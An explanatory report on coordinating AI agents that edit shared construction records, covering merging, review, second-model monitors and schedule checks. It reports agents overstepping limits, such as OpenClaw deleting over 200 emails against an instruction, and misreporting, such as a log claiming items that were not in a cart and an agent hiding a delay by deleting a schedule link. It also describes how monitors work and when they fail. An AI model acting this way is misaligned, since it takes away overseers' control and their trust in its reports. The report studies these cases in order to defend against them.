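CoAgent used about 15% more tokens than having agents take turns. In five of its 100 runs, an agent received the message but misjudged whether it mattered. That error rate may be acceptable for a task board, but it is too high for a financial register. The method also requires every tool to declare what it reads and writes and to provide a way to undo its effect. Before sending an email or making a payment, an agent has to wait for the agents ahead of it in the order to finish.

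### Separate copies merged later

Programmers often avoid interference by giving each person or agent a separate copy, called a branch:

1. The agent copies the project files and edits its copy.
2. Other people carry on editing the main version.
3. When the agent has finished, software compares both versions with the original and combines the changes.
4. If both sides changed the same lines, the software usually stops and asks somebody to choose.

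Nobody has to wait during the work, and a reviewer can read the agent's changes before they reach the main version. A good merge tool would flag the contingency register, because both sides changed the same balance. It would not flag the cranes, because the two agents changed different rows. It would combine their edits without a warning, and the merged version would release both cranes.

Problems build up while agents work in separate copies. Liu and colleagues grouped their test projects by how much the files depended on each other. With Sonnet, separate copies scored 82.1 in the group with the fewest dependencies and 36.3 in the group with the most. STORM scored 70.9 in the group with the most. By the time the copies were merged, each agent had built on choices that the others couldn't see.

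A careless merge rule can also cause updates to be lost again. If the software keeps whichever file has the later timestamp, the agent's newer register replaces the manager's, and the manager's changes are lost. Someone then has to repair the merge item by item, as with any other selective undo. Branches suit material with a clear owner and few outside dependencies, such as a drawing that only the designer edits.

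### Merging edits automatically

A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) is a way of storing data so that separate copies can combine their edits automatically. Each copy records edits as operations, such as "insert this word after that one" or "subtract 30,000". The operations are designed to give the same result in whatever order they arrive, so the copies are identical once each has received all of them. Nobody has to wait for a lock to make an edit.

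A CRDT that stores the contingency balance as a counter would apply both deductions and give 120,000. One that stores the balance as a single value and keeps only the latest save would lose one of the deductions. In the crane example, a CRDT would combine both releases, and every copy would show no crane left on site.

Copies that agree can therefore still be wrong. This also happens with text: if the designer changes a sentence to require a wider door while the contractor's agent adds a sentence ordering the narrow one, both sentences stay in the document and every reader sees the same contradiction.

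*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) tested how much automatic merging helps. The system combines a CRDT, a data structure that merges simultaneous edits automatically, with tools that let agents claim a file, see who holds it and message each other. It rejects a claim on a file that another agent holds. Agents can still edit a file without claiming it, but the log records it when they do.

In the main test, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 had ten minutes to write a financial ledger program. The same model then scored each program from 0 to 1. These are the averages for four of the six set-ups:

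| Set-up | Runs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, separate copies, later file wins | 12 | 0.456 |
| One agent | 32 | 0.544 |
| Two agents, CRDT only | 11 | 0.575 |
| Two agents, CRDT with instructions, claims and messages | 14 | 0.669 |

The CRDT alone did only slightly better than a single agent. The gap between separate copies and the full system is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less certain how much the claims and messages contributed. Seven runs with the CRDT and instructions to cooperate, but without the coordination tools, averaged 0.588, and seven runs are too few to establish that the tools raised the score. The result also comes from one model on one programming task, but it fits the crane example, since neither agent can tell from merged text what the other is about to do.

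### Agents from different firms

The contractor can coordinate its own agents, but it can't instruct an agent that the supplier runs. Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, propose a protocol, or set of message rules, for agents whose operators have no authority over each other. Suppose the supplier starts using an agent too, and both firms' agents want to change the delivery dates of the air-handling units:

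1. Each agent announces what it intends to change, and for how long the announcement holds.
2. A coordinating program sees that the announcements overlap and sends both agents a conflict report.
3. If nobody resolves the conflict in time, the coordinator freezes the contested dates.
4. A person with agreed authority decides, and the coordinator lifts the freeze.
5. The chosen agent saves its change with a fingerprint of the data it started from. The coordinator refuses the change if the data has since moved on.

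The protocol can require the coordinator to approve any change before it takes effect. Qian and colleagues recommend this between organisations. The parties would still have to agree beforehand who decides and which firm's copy prevails.

In a test, three agents reviewing code took 131.76 seconds when a person passed the work from one to the next and 27.38 seconds with the protocol, mostly because there was less waiting. The benchmark didn't measure how many overwrites the protocol prevents, which is what a project would most need to know.

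Announcements can also be incomplete, because an agent often discovers what it needs to change only while working, as Lyu and colleagues note. People who edit directly on the platform would have to announce their changes too. Otherwise, the coordinator could approve an agent's change while somebody is typing in the same field.

### Old values in handover notes

An agent can work from an outdated value without reading the record. Some systems split a task among several agents and pass the first agent's notes to the next. If those notes give the contingency balance as 200,000, the next agent may use that figure even if the balance has since changed.

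In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested whether outdated conclusions mislead small open models on tasks such as adding up transactions. The models always received enough evidence to work out the right answer. When they were also given only an outdated conclusion, four models followed it in 69% to 97% of cases. When a correct, current conclusion was added, the larger models almost never followed the outdated one, even when it appeared 32 times. A model with 1.7 billion parameters still chose the outdated answer about half the time.

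Average accuracy was 73.7% when the models received both the old and current notes and 94.8% when they received only the current one. The researchers knew which note was current, so a real system would probably gain less. On two sets of questions based on published texts, the gains were 10 and 7 percentage points. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. Commercial agents generally use far more capable models, which old notes may mislead less often. But the test provides no evidence that an agent can reliably spot an old figure when it sees no newer one.

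A version check may not stop an agent from saving a balance calculated from an outdated handover note. If the agent first fetches the register's current version number, as the tool requires, the number matches and the platform accepts the save. A handover note should therefore give the location of the balance instead of the amount, and the instructions should tell the next agent to read it there. If a note has to include a figure, it should also state when the figure was read and from which version of the register, and the agent that corrects the figure should delete the old one.

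### One fact in two systems

A version check works only within one platform. It can't protect a delivery date that appears on the task board, in the schedule and in the supplier's order system, because each has its own version numbers. STORM and AgentRoom both keep files in one shared workspace, and Khan's main model assumes a single store, so their results offer little guidance on information held in several systems.

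Automatic synchronisation can make overwrites harder to notice. Suppose a program syncs the board and the schedule every 15 minutes and, where they conflict, keeps the more recent change. At 10:02, after a call with the supplier, the planner moves the delivery to 16 May in the schedule. At 10:05, the agent enters 14 May on the board, using meeting minutes that predate the call. At 10:15, the program copies 14 May into the schedule. Both systems now show the wrong date, so a nightly comparison would find no discrepancy.

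The safest arrangement is to keep the date in one place and have the other systems display it or link to it. If a platform can't do that, the team can copy the date in one direction only and give people and agents read-only access to the copies. The agent then has one place to write, and a version check there protects the date.

Some facts have to remain editable in two systems, perhaps because a supplier won't give up its own order list. The agent should then update the agreed source first and the copy second, and report any write that fails, since the connection may drop between the two updates. Each copy should record which version of the source it came from. A program can compare the copies with the source every night and send any differences to a named person instead of choosing which version to keep.

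### Choosing a remedy for each record

Before adding any of these mechanisms, the project team should ask whether the agent needs to work at the same time as everybody else. In the example with the faulty software, CoAgent saved about 17 seconds compared with taking turns. That may matter to a company running hundreds of agents, but few construction registers need the extra speed.

For the hospital extension, the parties might choose as follows:

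| Record | Remedy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency register | One line per deduction, with the platform calculating the balance and checking the limit | Deductions give the same total in any order |
| Decision log | New entries only, with a version check on corrections | New entries rarely clash, but a correction replaces text |
| Task board | Version check on each task | Two people seldom edit the same task at once, and redoing an edit is quick |
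| Equipment list | Short lock on the whole list | The rule about cranes depends on several rows |
| Schedule | One editor at a time, in a booked period | Moving one task can move many others |
| Drawings | Separate copies, merged by the designer | One firm owns them, and changes take days |
| Minutes during a meeting | Editor that merges text automatically, then one person reads the whole | Several people type at once and may contradict each other |
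| Delivery dates | One source, with read-only copies elsewhere | No version check covers several platforms |

If the platform has no locks or version checks, the contractor can run the agent at a fixed time when nobody else is normally editing, such as 18:00 to 18:30. The agent should still reread each item immediately before saving, in case someone working late has changed it.

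## Reviewing an agent's changes before they take effect

A version check won't catch a wrong delivery date if nobody else has changed the task in the meantime. Permissions won't stop the mistake either, because the contractor's agent needs the right to edit dates. Someone who knows the project can still catch it by reviewing the change before the other firms act on it. This works only if the platform holds the change until it has been reviewed, and if the reviewer has enough time and the right information to spot the error.

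### Five forms of review

Suppose the agent updates the board after the weekly meeting and confuses the installation of the air-handling units with their delivery. The contractor could have a person review its work in any of these ways.

| Form of review | What the reviewer sees | Errors that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | One tool call, such as "set the date of task 212 to 14 May", before it runs | The wrong task, if the request shows only its number, and edits that do harm only in combination |
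| Approval of a plan | The steps the agent intends to take, before the first one | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
| Suggested edits | Each proposed insertion and deletion, marked in the document | Edits the agent forgot to propose, and effects on other documents |
| Separate branch with a merge request | Everything the agent changed in its own copy, as one diff, before it reaches the main version | Small errors in a long diff, and conflicts with records outside the branch |
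| Review after the fact | The live record and its change history | Any error, until somebody looks |

Reviewing the agent's plan would not have caught the mistake about the air-handling units. The plan would have said "change the delivery date", which is correct, and the agent would have picked the wrong task later, when it searched the board. People do seem to give plans more attention than single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to run a single action. Users may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, so these figures don't show how many errors they found.

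Suggested edits suit minutes and decision logs, where a reviewer can judge each line separately. Notion lets users ask its agents to propose changes, which the users then approve one at a time. Merge requests come from software development and depend on branches, which few registers have. A team can get much the same effect by having the agent write its proposed changes to a separate table.

Review after the fact is the easiest kind to set up, because the agent never has to wait. But Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a checkpoint after a payment, a sent message or a changed record comes too late for consent. They examined 63 public papers and documents, most about agent systems. Forty clearly described the tools, but only six made clear where a person could step in. Vendors may have controls that they don't publish, so a buyer should ask.

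### Why the reviewer needs the diff

An agent usually ends its run with a summary. The same model that made the mistake writes this summary, so it is likely to repeat it. Compare the two descriptions of the agent's edit:

- **Summary:** "Updated the delivery date of the air-handling units."
- **Diff:** "Task 212, *Install air-handling units*: date changed from 30 April to 14 May."

The summary matches the minutes and gives the reviewer no reason to object. The diff includes the task's title, which shows that the agent changed the wrong task. Because software produces the diff, the agent's misunderstanding can't affect it.

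Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed people relying on an agent's own account of its work. They ran three studies, each with twelve people, using an agent that operates a web browser. In one run of the first study, the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, according to its log. The participant read the log and believed it, but the cart held only two items. In another task, the agent couldn't find an aquarium's youth price in six runs and estimated one instead. Only three of the participants noticed.

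In the second study, people judged whether finished answers were correct. They recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so difficulty may explain part of the gap. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A reviewer can therefore approve a wrong result because the steps described seem sensible.

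A diff shows what will change but not whether it should, so the reviewer also needs the source, in this case the sentence from the minutes. A long diff is tiring to read. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) recommend a "semantic diff", which shows the operation behind a group of changes. If one formula fills 500 cells, the reviewer reads the formula once. Software should still list any cell that doesn't follow the formula, because a single overwritten number is easy to miss among 500.

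### Telling an agent to wait

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, lost emails to an agent that she had told to ask first. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own computers. Press reports based on her posts give this sequence:

1. Yue tried the agent on a small test inbox for weeks, and it worked well.
2. She connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete. According to TechBriefly (2026), she added "don't action until I tell you to".
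3. The inbox was much larger, and the agent ran short of room. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the program replaced earlier text with a shorter version, a step called compaction. The instruction to wait was lost in the process, as Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, explains.
4. The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

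Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said the test inbox had made her overconfident, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The evidence for the event is her own account, and the reports don't include a full agent trace, so the explanation in step 3 is less certain than the deletion itself. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports the deletion of the entire inbox in its headline but of hundreds of emails in its text.

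Whatever made the agent ignore Yue's instruction, nothing outside the model enforced it, and the agent's login already allowed it to delete messages. An enforced gate is a rule in the platform, or in a program between the agent and the platform, that blocks any change without a recorded approval. With read-only access to the inbox, OpenClaw could have suggested deletions but could not have made them.

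For the hospital's decision log, a gate could work like this:

1. The agent's account can submit a proposed correction but can't save one.
2. The platform shows the diff to a named reviewer, who signs in with a separate account that the agent can't use.
3. The reviewer approves that exact diff, and the platform saves it.
4. If the entry has changed since the agent proposed the correction, the approval lapses and the agent has to submit a new one.
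5. If nobody answers, the correction stays unsaved.

The contractor can test whether approval is enforced by telling the agent to save a correction without approval in a copy of the project. If the save succeeds, the agent can make changes without review. The test is worth running on any feature that a user turns on by asking for it, such as Notion's suggested edits, because the agent may still have permission to edit directly. The site manager also needs a way to suspend the agent's account from a phone.

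### How many errors reviewers catch

Many organisations rely on people to check agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. There is much less evidence about how well people do this. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most research is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks.

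By default, Claude Code used to ask users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's figures from August 2026 put the rate at 97%. People who see many requests may stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. But a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers have stopped reading, since most requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

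Anthropic had a research vendor test whether people read approval requests by planting a clearly dangerous command in one request per session. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The true rate may well be higher among people protecting their own projects, since the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in a low figure, because it was arguing for a product that replaces such requests. Low stakes don't easily explain the decline within a session, though, because the testers had just as little at stake at the beginning.

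In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses with a confidence rating, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's approval is therefore only weak evidence that a change is correct.

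Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap doesn't show that slower reading alone would have caught more. Skill in Python helped, with success rising from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, but experience with AI agents did not. If the same holds for construction, a planner should review changes to dates and a fire consultant changes to fire ratings, even if neither has used an agent before.

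Seeing the agent fail helped people catch silent defects, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 when the previous task had ended in an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small, but a warning email after an incident may not keep reviewers alert for long.

Sabouri and colleagues tested whether people do better when they follow an agent's work as it happens. Their spreadsheet agent, PISTA, stops whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. It explains the step, shows the formula and lets the user correct it. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, completed one financial task with PISTA and one with a control version, which edited the spreadsheet directly and then gave a summary. The tasks involved lookup formulas, totals and removing duplicates.

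| Result per session | PISTA | Control version |
|---|---|---|
| Issues found | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Share of the task's requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Points covered when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

Participants clearly understood more of what PISTA had done, and most felt more like co-owners of the result. The evidence that they caught more errors is much weaker, because the paper reports no significance test for the issues found and the count includes some that the tool itself pointed out. The finished spreadsheets were hardly any better. One participant said that trusting PISTA more made thorough checking feel less necessary, which could offset the benefit in daily use.

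The PISTA paper concludes that people need to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better review afterwards isn't enough. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) likewise argues that nobody can reliably catch an agent's errors from its output alone. But the control version in the PISTA study offered a summary, so the experiment can't show whether step-by-step review is better than a good diff.

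### More changes than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. It covers 196,212 pull requests (GitHub's name for merge requests) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

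The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share approved without a comment stayed at about half. The total number of pull requests also grew, so if the figures share a starting point, about nine times as many pull requests went without human review at the end as at the start.

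Despite this, the company merged most of its pull requests, and the share it reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is reasonable, since the company's staff would probably have noticed and reversed a wave of badly broken code.

These rates can't show that review was unnecessary. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality when review has become more lenient. A reversal happens only after somebody notices a problem, so neither rate counts hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain. He et al. acknowledge these limitations.

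Reversal figures would mean even less for a project register, where a wrong entry looks as valid as a right one. People who notice a wrong date usually type in the right one, which the platform doesn't count as a reversal. To learn how accurate the agent's changes are, the project team has to compare some of them with the minutes or drawings they came from.

### Sorting changes by consequence

If people can't review everything carefully, they should spend their time on the changes that could do the most harm. Shi and DiFranzo recommend checkpoints before changes that are hard to reverse, that affect people other than the user, or about which there is a lot of uncertainty. A shared project also has to consider who will act on a record. Three questions cover most cases:

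| Question | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reversibility:** what would it take to undo the change? | Restoring one value | Correcting several linked items | Nobody can fully undo it |
| **Reach:** who and what does it affect? | One item that only the contractor uses | Several items, or one other firm | All parties, or people outside the project |
| **Reliance:** what will people do because of it? | Nothing before the next routine check | Plan their work around it | Build, buy, pay or make a claim |

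One "high" answer is enough to require full review. Adding up the scores could miss a change that is easy to undo and affects only one firm, but can still lead that firm to order the wrong part. A comment on a task would usually be low or medium on all three questions, while a formal notice to the client would be high on all three.

The parties should agree on the answers in advance for each tool and field, so that a program can sort the changes. The agent shouldn't classify its own changes, since it would carry any misunderstanding into the classification. The program should also send a change to full review if the agent's search returned more than one plausible task. Dates in the schedule need further checks.

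Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without a separate check because people can review those edits through version control. That is sensible for a programmer working on a private branch, but not for a shared project board that four firms read all day. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the agent work without approvals on all his own code but reviews each action when the work touches other teams.

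### What a lighter review gives up

Suppose the hospital's agent takes on more work and makes 240 changes a week. Reviewing them all at three minutes each would take 12 hours. The contractor could instead spend ten minutes on each of the 24 most important changes and three minutes on each of 20 others picked at random, which would take five hours in total.

The saving of seven hours means that 196 changes a week take effect without anyone reading them. If one of the 216 lighter changes is wrong, the chance that it falls in the sample is about 9%. If five are wrong, the chance of finding even one is at most 39%. The sample can reveal that the agent has started to make many mistakes, but it can't be relied on to stop any particular one. (An audit needs its own sample size.)

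A comparison using invented error rates shows what the project gains in return. Suppose two of the 24 important changes and six of the others are wrong each week. Suppose also that reviewers catch 40% of errors in three minutes, which is close to the rate in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, and 70% in ten minutes.

| | Reviewing all 240 for 3 minutes | Reviewing 24 for 10 minutes and 20 for 3 |
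|---|---|---|
| Weighty errors caught per week | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Lighter errors caught per week | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Hours of review | 12 | 5 |

The lighter review catches half as many errors overall but more of the serious ones. This is worthwhile only if the changes are sorted correctly and the less serious errors are easy to fix. Small errors can also add up, for instance if the agent rounds every quantity in an order list down slightly. To reduce this risk, the reviewer should look at the changes from one run together and, if they find an error in the sample, check every change of the same kind.

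The shorter list may also help reviewers concentrate. They would check about nine changes per working day instead of about 48, which is close to the point where Anthropic's testers had almost stopped noticing the dangerous command. The contractor can test its reviewers by occasionally planting a known error among the proposed changes and blocking the platform from saving it. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the review needs more time, a better diff or a different reviewer.

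Accuracy alone doesn't show how much review an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### Review by a second model

A second language model can check every change without getting tired. Anthropic introduced such a check for Claude Code in March 2026, in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and describes how it works:

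1. The agent proposes an action. Reading files and other harmless steps go ahead without a check.
2. For the rest, the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving.
3. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass examines what the first one flagged.
4. If the second model blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

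In the study with planted commands, the second model blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The human testers rejected only six that it had let through, so the two checks together would have blocked 943. Hurried approval of individual actions adds very little to such a check, though careful human review might add more.

The check did somewhat worse on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the second model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up" as permission to delete. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. All these figures are the company's own measurements, and 52 cases is a small sample.

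A check like this is designed to catch dangerous actions, such as mass deletion or sending data outside the company. It would probably miss the mistake about the air-handling units, because changing a date isn't dangerous in itself and the second model isn't given the search results that would reveal the wrong task. To catch that error, the contractor would need a different check, in which a model compares the diff with the minutes.

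A second model that reviews the agent's changes may misread meeting minutes in the same way the agent did. Suppose 5% of the agent's changes are wrong. If the second model catches 80% of those errors, 1% of all changes are wrong and still pass. But if half the errors come from ambiguous wording that both models misunderstand, and the second model catches 80% of the other half, 3% of all changes are wrong and still pass.

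There is some evidence that models tend to notice the same problems. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers with the help of 45 scientists. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. These figures measure overlap in what reviewers noticed, and the overlap in what they missed could be larger or smaller. The AI reviewers were still useful, since 81.8% of the points that only they raised were correct. A person would have to spend time rejecting the rest.

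The second reviewer can sometimes be an ordinary program instead of a model. The comparison program from the agent's tests can also check the agent's live edits to the decision log, and it can't misread an ambiguous sentence because it doesn't interpret text. The contractor should use such programs wherever it can state the rule exactly, and use a second model for questions of meaning.

When the two models disagree, the platform should hold the change and show the diff, the source and the objection to the person responsible for the record, such as the contractor's planner for a delivery date or the client's project manager for an approval. Letting the agent rephrase its proposal until the second model accepts it would defeat the purpose of the check, and a vote among several models could repeat a mistake they share. Even when the models agree, a person should review the most consequential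 changes. Anthropic still advises human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

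## Checking an agent's changes to a schedule

A diff shows a reviewer everything an edit has changed in a decision log, but not in a schedule, where the planning program calculates most dates from other entries. One edited line can move dates that nobody touched, and a harmful edit can leave the finish date unchanged. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes a schedule as a "model of time" that can help people analyse how a change affects a whole programme. An agent's edit changes this model, so the reviewer has to run the calculation again to check it.

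### How a schedule calculates its dates

An activity is a piece of work with a duration. A dependency, or link, is a rule about order, such as "testing starts when installation has finished". Suppose part of the hospital's schedule looks like this:

| Activity | Working days | Starts after |
|---|---|---|
| A: prepare the plant room | 10 | – |
| B: fit the ducts | 15 | A |
| C: install the air-handling units | 12 | A |
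| D: test the ventilation | 5 | B and C |

The program first works forwards. Each activity starts when the last of its predecessors has finished, and its finish is that day plus its duration:

1. A finishes at the end of day 10.
2. B finishes on day 10 + 15 = 25.
3. C finishes on day 10 + 12 = 22.
4. D has to wait for B, so it finishes on day 25 + 5 = 30.

Then the program works backwards from day 30 to find the latest day each activity could finish without delaying the project. D needs five days, so B and C must both finish by day 25. C is due to finish on day 22, so it has three days of float, meaning it could finish up to three days late without delaying the project. A, B and D have no float. They form the critical path, the longest chain of dependent activities, which sets the project's finish date.

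Float can disappear without any change to the finish date. If installation takes 15 days instead of 12, the project still finishes on day 30, but C has no float left. A reviewer who looks only at the finish date would not notice that the supplier now has no room for delay.

### One deleted link

Suppose the site manager tells the contractor's agent, "Installing the units will take 16 days. Keep the finish on day 30." The agent changes C's duration, and the program moves the finish to day 31. To keep the finish on day 30, the agent deletes the link from C to D.

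| Version | C finishes | D starts | Project finishes | Float of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Day 22 | Day 26 | Day 30 | 3 days |
| C takes 16 days | Day 26 | Day 27 | Day 31 | 0 days |
| C takes 16 days, link deleted | Day 26 | Day 26 | Day 30 | 4 days |

The last version of the schedule has the testers starting on the morning of the last installation day, before all the units are in place. It still looks better than the original because C appears to have more float. With no task after it, C only has to finish by the end of the project.

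Language models sometimes drop a rule when revising a plan. *ALAS* (2025), a paper on planning with several models, reports that critical constraints "frequently get dropped" when models solve complex scheduling problems over several rounds. The models were older and the examples included plans for a family reunion, so the paper does not show how often a current agent would delete a link in a construction schedule.

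There may be a good reason for deleting the link. Perhaps the last unit serves only a storeroom, and testing can begin without it. Even then, the planner should keep the link but let D start one day before C finishes. That also gives day 30, but later delays to C still push D back. If installation grows to 18 days, the schedule with the adjusted link shows day 32, while the one without a link still shows day 30.

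### Comparing what the agent entered

The check should separate what somebody entered from what the program calculated. One edit may change hundreds of calculated dates, so a diff of all dates would make the cause hard to find. In the example, a diff of the entries has two lines, and the second shows the problematic change.

Deleting a link is only one way to get back to day 30. Any of the following edits would do it as well:

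| Entry | Edit that restores day 30 | What the reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Cut testing from five days to four | Have the testers agreed? |
| Constraint, a date that somebody fixes by hand | Fix the start of testing on day 26 | Why override the links? |
| Calendar, the days on which people work | Put the installers on a six-day week | Has the supplier agreed to Saturdays? |
| Actual date, when work really started or finished | Record that installation began a day earlier | What do the site records show? |

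The calendar row assumes that the project starts on a Monday and everyone else works five days a week. Installation would then finish on day 24, the Thursday of the fifth week.

Constraints are easy to create by accident. In some planning programs, including Microsoft Project, typing a start date into an automatically scheduled task creates one. If an agent enters day 26 as the start of testing, the schedule looks the same at first. If the ducts later take only 12 days and the units are on time, testing could begin on day 23, but the constraint would keep it on day 26.

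Each entry in the diff should have a reason and a source. For the agent's two edits, the list might read:

| Change | Reason given | Source | Planner's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| C from 12 to 16 days | Supplier needs more time on site | Supplier's email of 12 May | Accept |
| Link from C to D deleted | Finish must stay on day 30 | None | Reject |

The second reason describes the result somebody wanted. A valid reason for changing a link has to be about the work, for example that the testers don't need a particular unit. The planner should also open the email, because the agent could have misread it or cited the wrong one.

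### Recalculating before and after

The planner, or a small program, can find out what each edit does to the dates by working on a copy:

1. Recalculate the schedule as it was before the agent's run, in case somebody saved it without doing so. It finishes on day 30.
2. Enter only the new facts, in this case the 16 days for C. The finish moves to day 31.
3. Enter the agent's other edits. The finish returns to day 30, so something among them has removed a day.
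4. Take each of those edits out in turn and recalculate. Restoring the link brings back day 31, so the link is the cause.

Step 2 has to come before step 3. If the program deleted the link before lengthening C, the finish would stay on day 30 and no delay would appear. Step 4 can miss something if the agent made two edits that each hide the delay. For example, if the agent deleted the link and cut testing to four days, undoing either edit alone would still give day 30. The difference between the finish dates in steps 2 and 3 would still reveal the problem.

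Besides the finish date, the comparison should show the supplier whether its own start has moved and show the planner which activities have joined or left the critical path. When C takes 16 days and the link is in place, B gains a day of float and is no longer critical. Adding workers to the ducts would have been sensible the week before, but it would no longer bring the finish date forward.

### Testing the schedule as a whole

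A reviewer can find some faults without comparing the schedule to an earlier version. GAO's *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015) sets out ten best practices for a reliable schedule. Five of them, as listed on a page about the guide by the consultancy Humphreys & Associates, apply directly to an agent's edits: sequencing all activities, confirming that the critical path is valid, keeping total float reasonable, updating the schedule with actual progress and logic, and maintaining a baseline.

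A program can check the sequence by looking for open ends. Every activity except the first should have a predecessor, and every activity except the last should have a successor. In the example, C has no successor after the agent deletes the link, so the program would flag it. However, if an agent linked C to the handover of the building instead of to the test, C would have a successor and the program would not flag it. Testing would still start too early, and only the diff of links would show the change.

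Rules of this kind can't show whether a sequence makes sense on site. *Feasibility Study on the Application of Large Language Models to Scheduling Operations* (2026) notes that existing tools mainly check numbers and fixed rules and have limited ability to assess construction logic or consistency with the contract. Someone who knows how the units work has to decide whether testing can begin without the last one.

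### Progress and dates in the past

The data date is the date to which progress is reported. A schedule should show only actual events before that date and only expected events after it. A program can therefore check that no activity has an actual start or finish later than the data date, and that no unfinished work has a planned date before it.

Suppose the installers report at the end of day 20 that C needs six more days of work. C should then finish on day 26. If the agent enters the six days but leaves the data date at day 15, the program may plan the remaining work from day 16 and show C finishing on day 21, which is five days too early even though the duration is right.

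Changes to dates that the parties have already accepted need a separate check. Suppose the accepted update for day 20 records that installation began on day 11. For the next update, the agent reads the site diary, finds the first mention of the units on day 14, and changes the start to day 14. The supplier now appears to have started three days late, although the diary may have left out the first three days. A program should compare all actual dates with the last accepted update and list those that have changed. If a correction is justified, the planner can make it in the new update, with the reason, and leave the old update unchanged.

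This check will matter more if agents also collect the progress data. In *Structuring Knowledge for AI-Driven Schedule Management in Digital Construction Twins*, Lay Herrera, Gillet and colleagues (2026) propose combining data captured on site with agent workflows to track progress. An agent could then set an actual date in the schedule from its reading of a photograph or a diary, so the source attached to that date should be the photograph or diary page itself.

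### Protecting the baseline

The agreed baseline has the hospital project finishing on day 30. With the longer installation, the current schedule shows day 31, so the project is a day late. If an agent saves the current schedule as the new baseline, both show day 31 and the delay disappears from every report. An agent might do this because somebody asked it to "bring the baseline up to date", a request that a planner would probably question.

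According to MPUG's summary of GAO's guide, the baseline should be under configuration management, meaning that it changes only through a formal, recorded decision. The contractor's agent has read-only access to the baseline. The client also keeps a second copy where the contractor can't edit it. Before each monthly report, a program compares the two copies and stops if they differ.

When the parties agree on a new baseline, perhaps because the client has added a ward, they should keep a copy of the old one. Otherwise nobody can work out how much of the later finish came from the new ward and how much from earlier delays.

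### The schedule as evidence of delay

A contractor that wants more time or money for a delay usually has to show how the delaying event moved the finish date. The first core principle in the Society of Construction Law's *SCL Delay and Disruption Protocol* (2017), a guide to assessing extensions of time and compensation, is "Programme and records", where "programme" is the British term for a schedule. According to Glover's *The SCL Delay and Disruption Protocol*, the Protocol has no legal force unless a contract adopts it, which is very rare, but people often use it as a benchmark for delay analysis.

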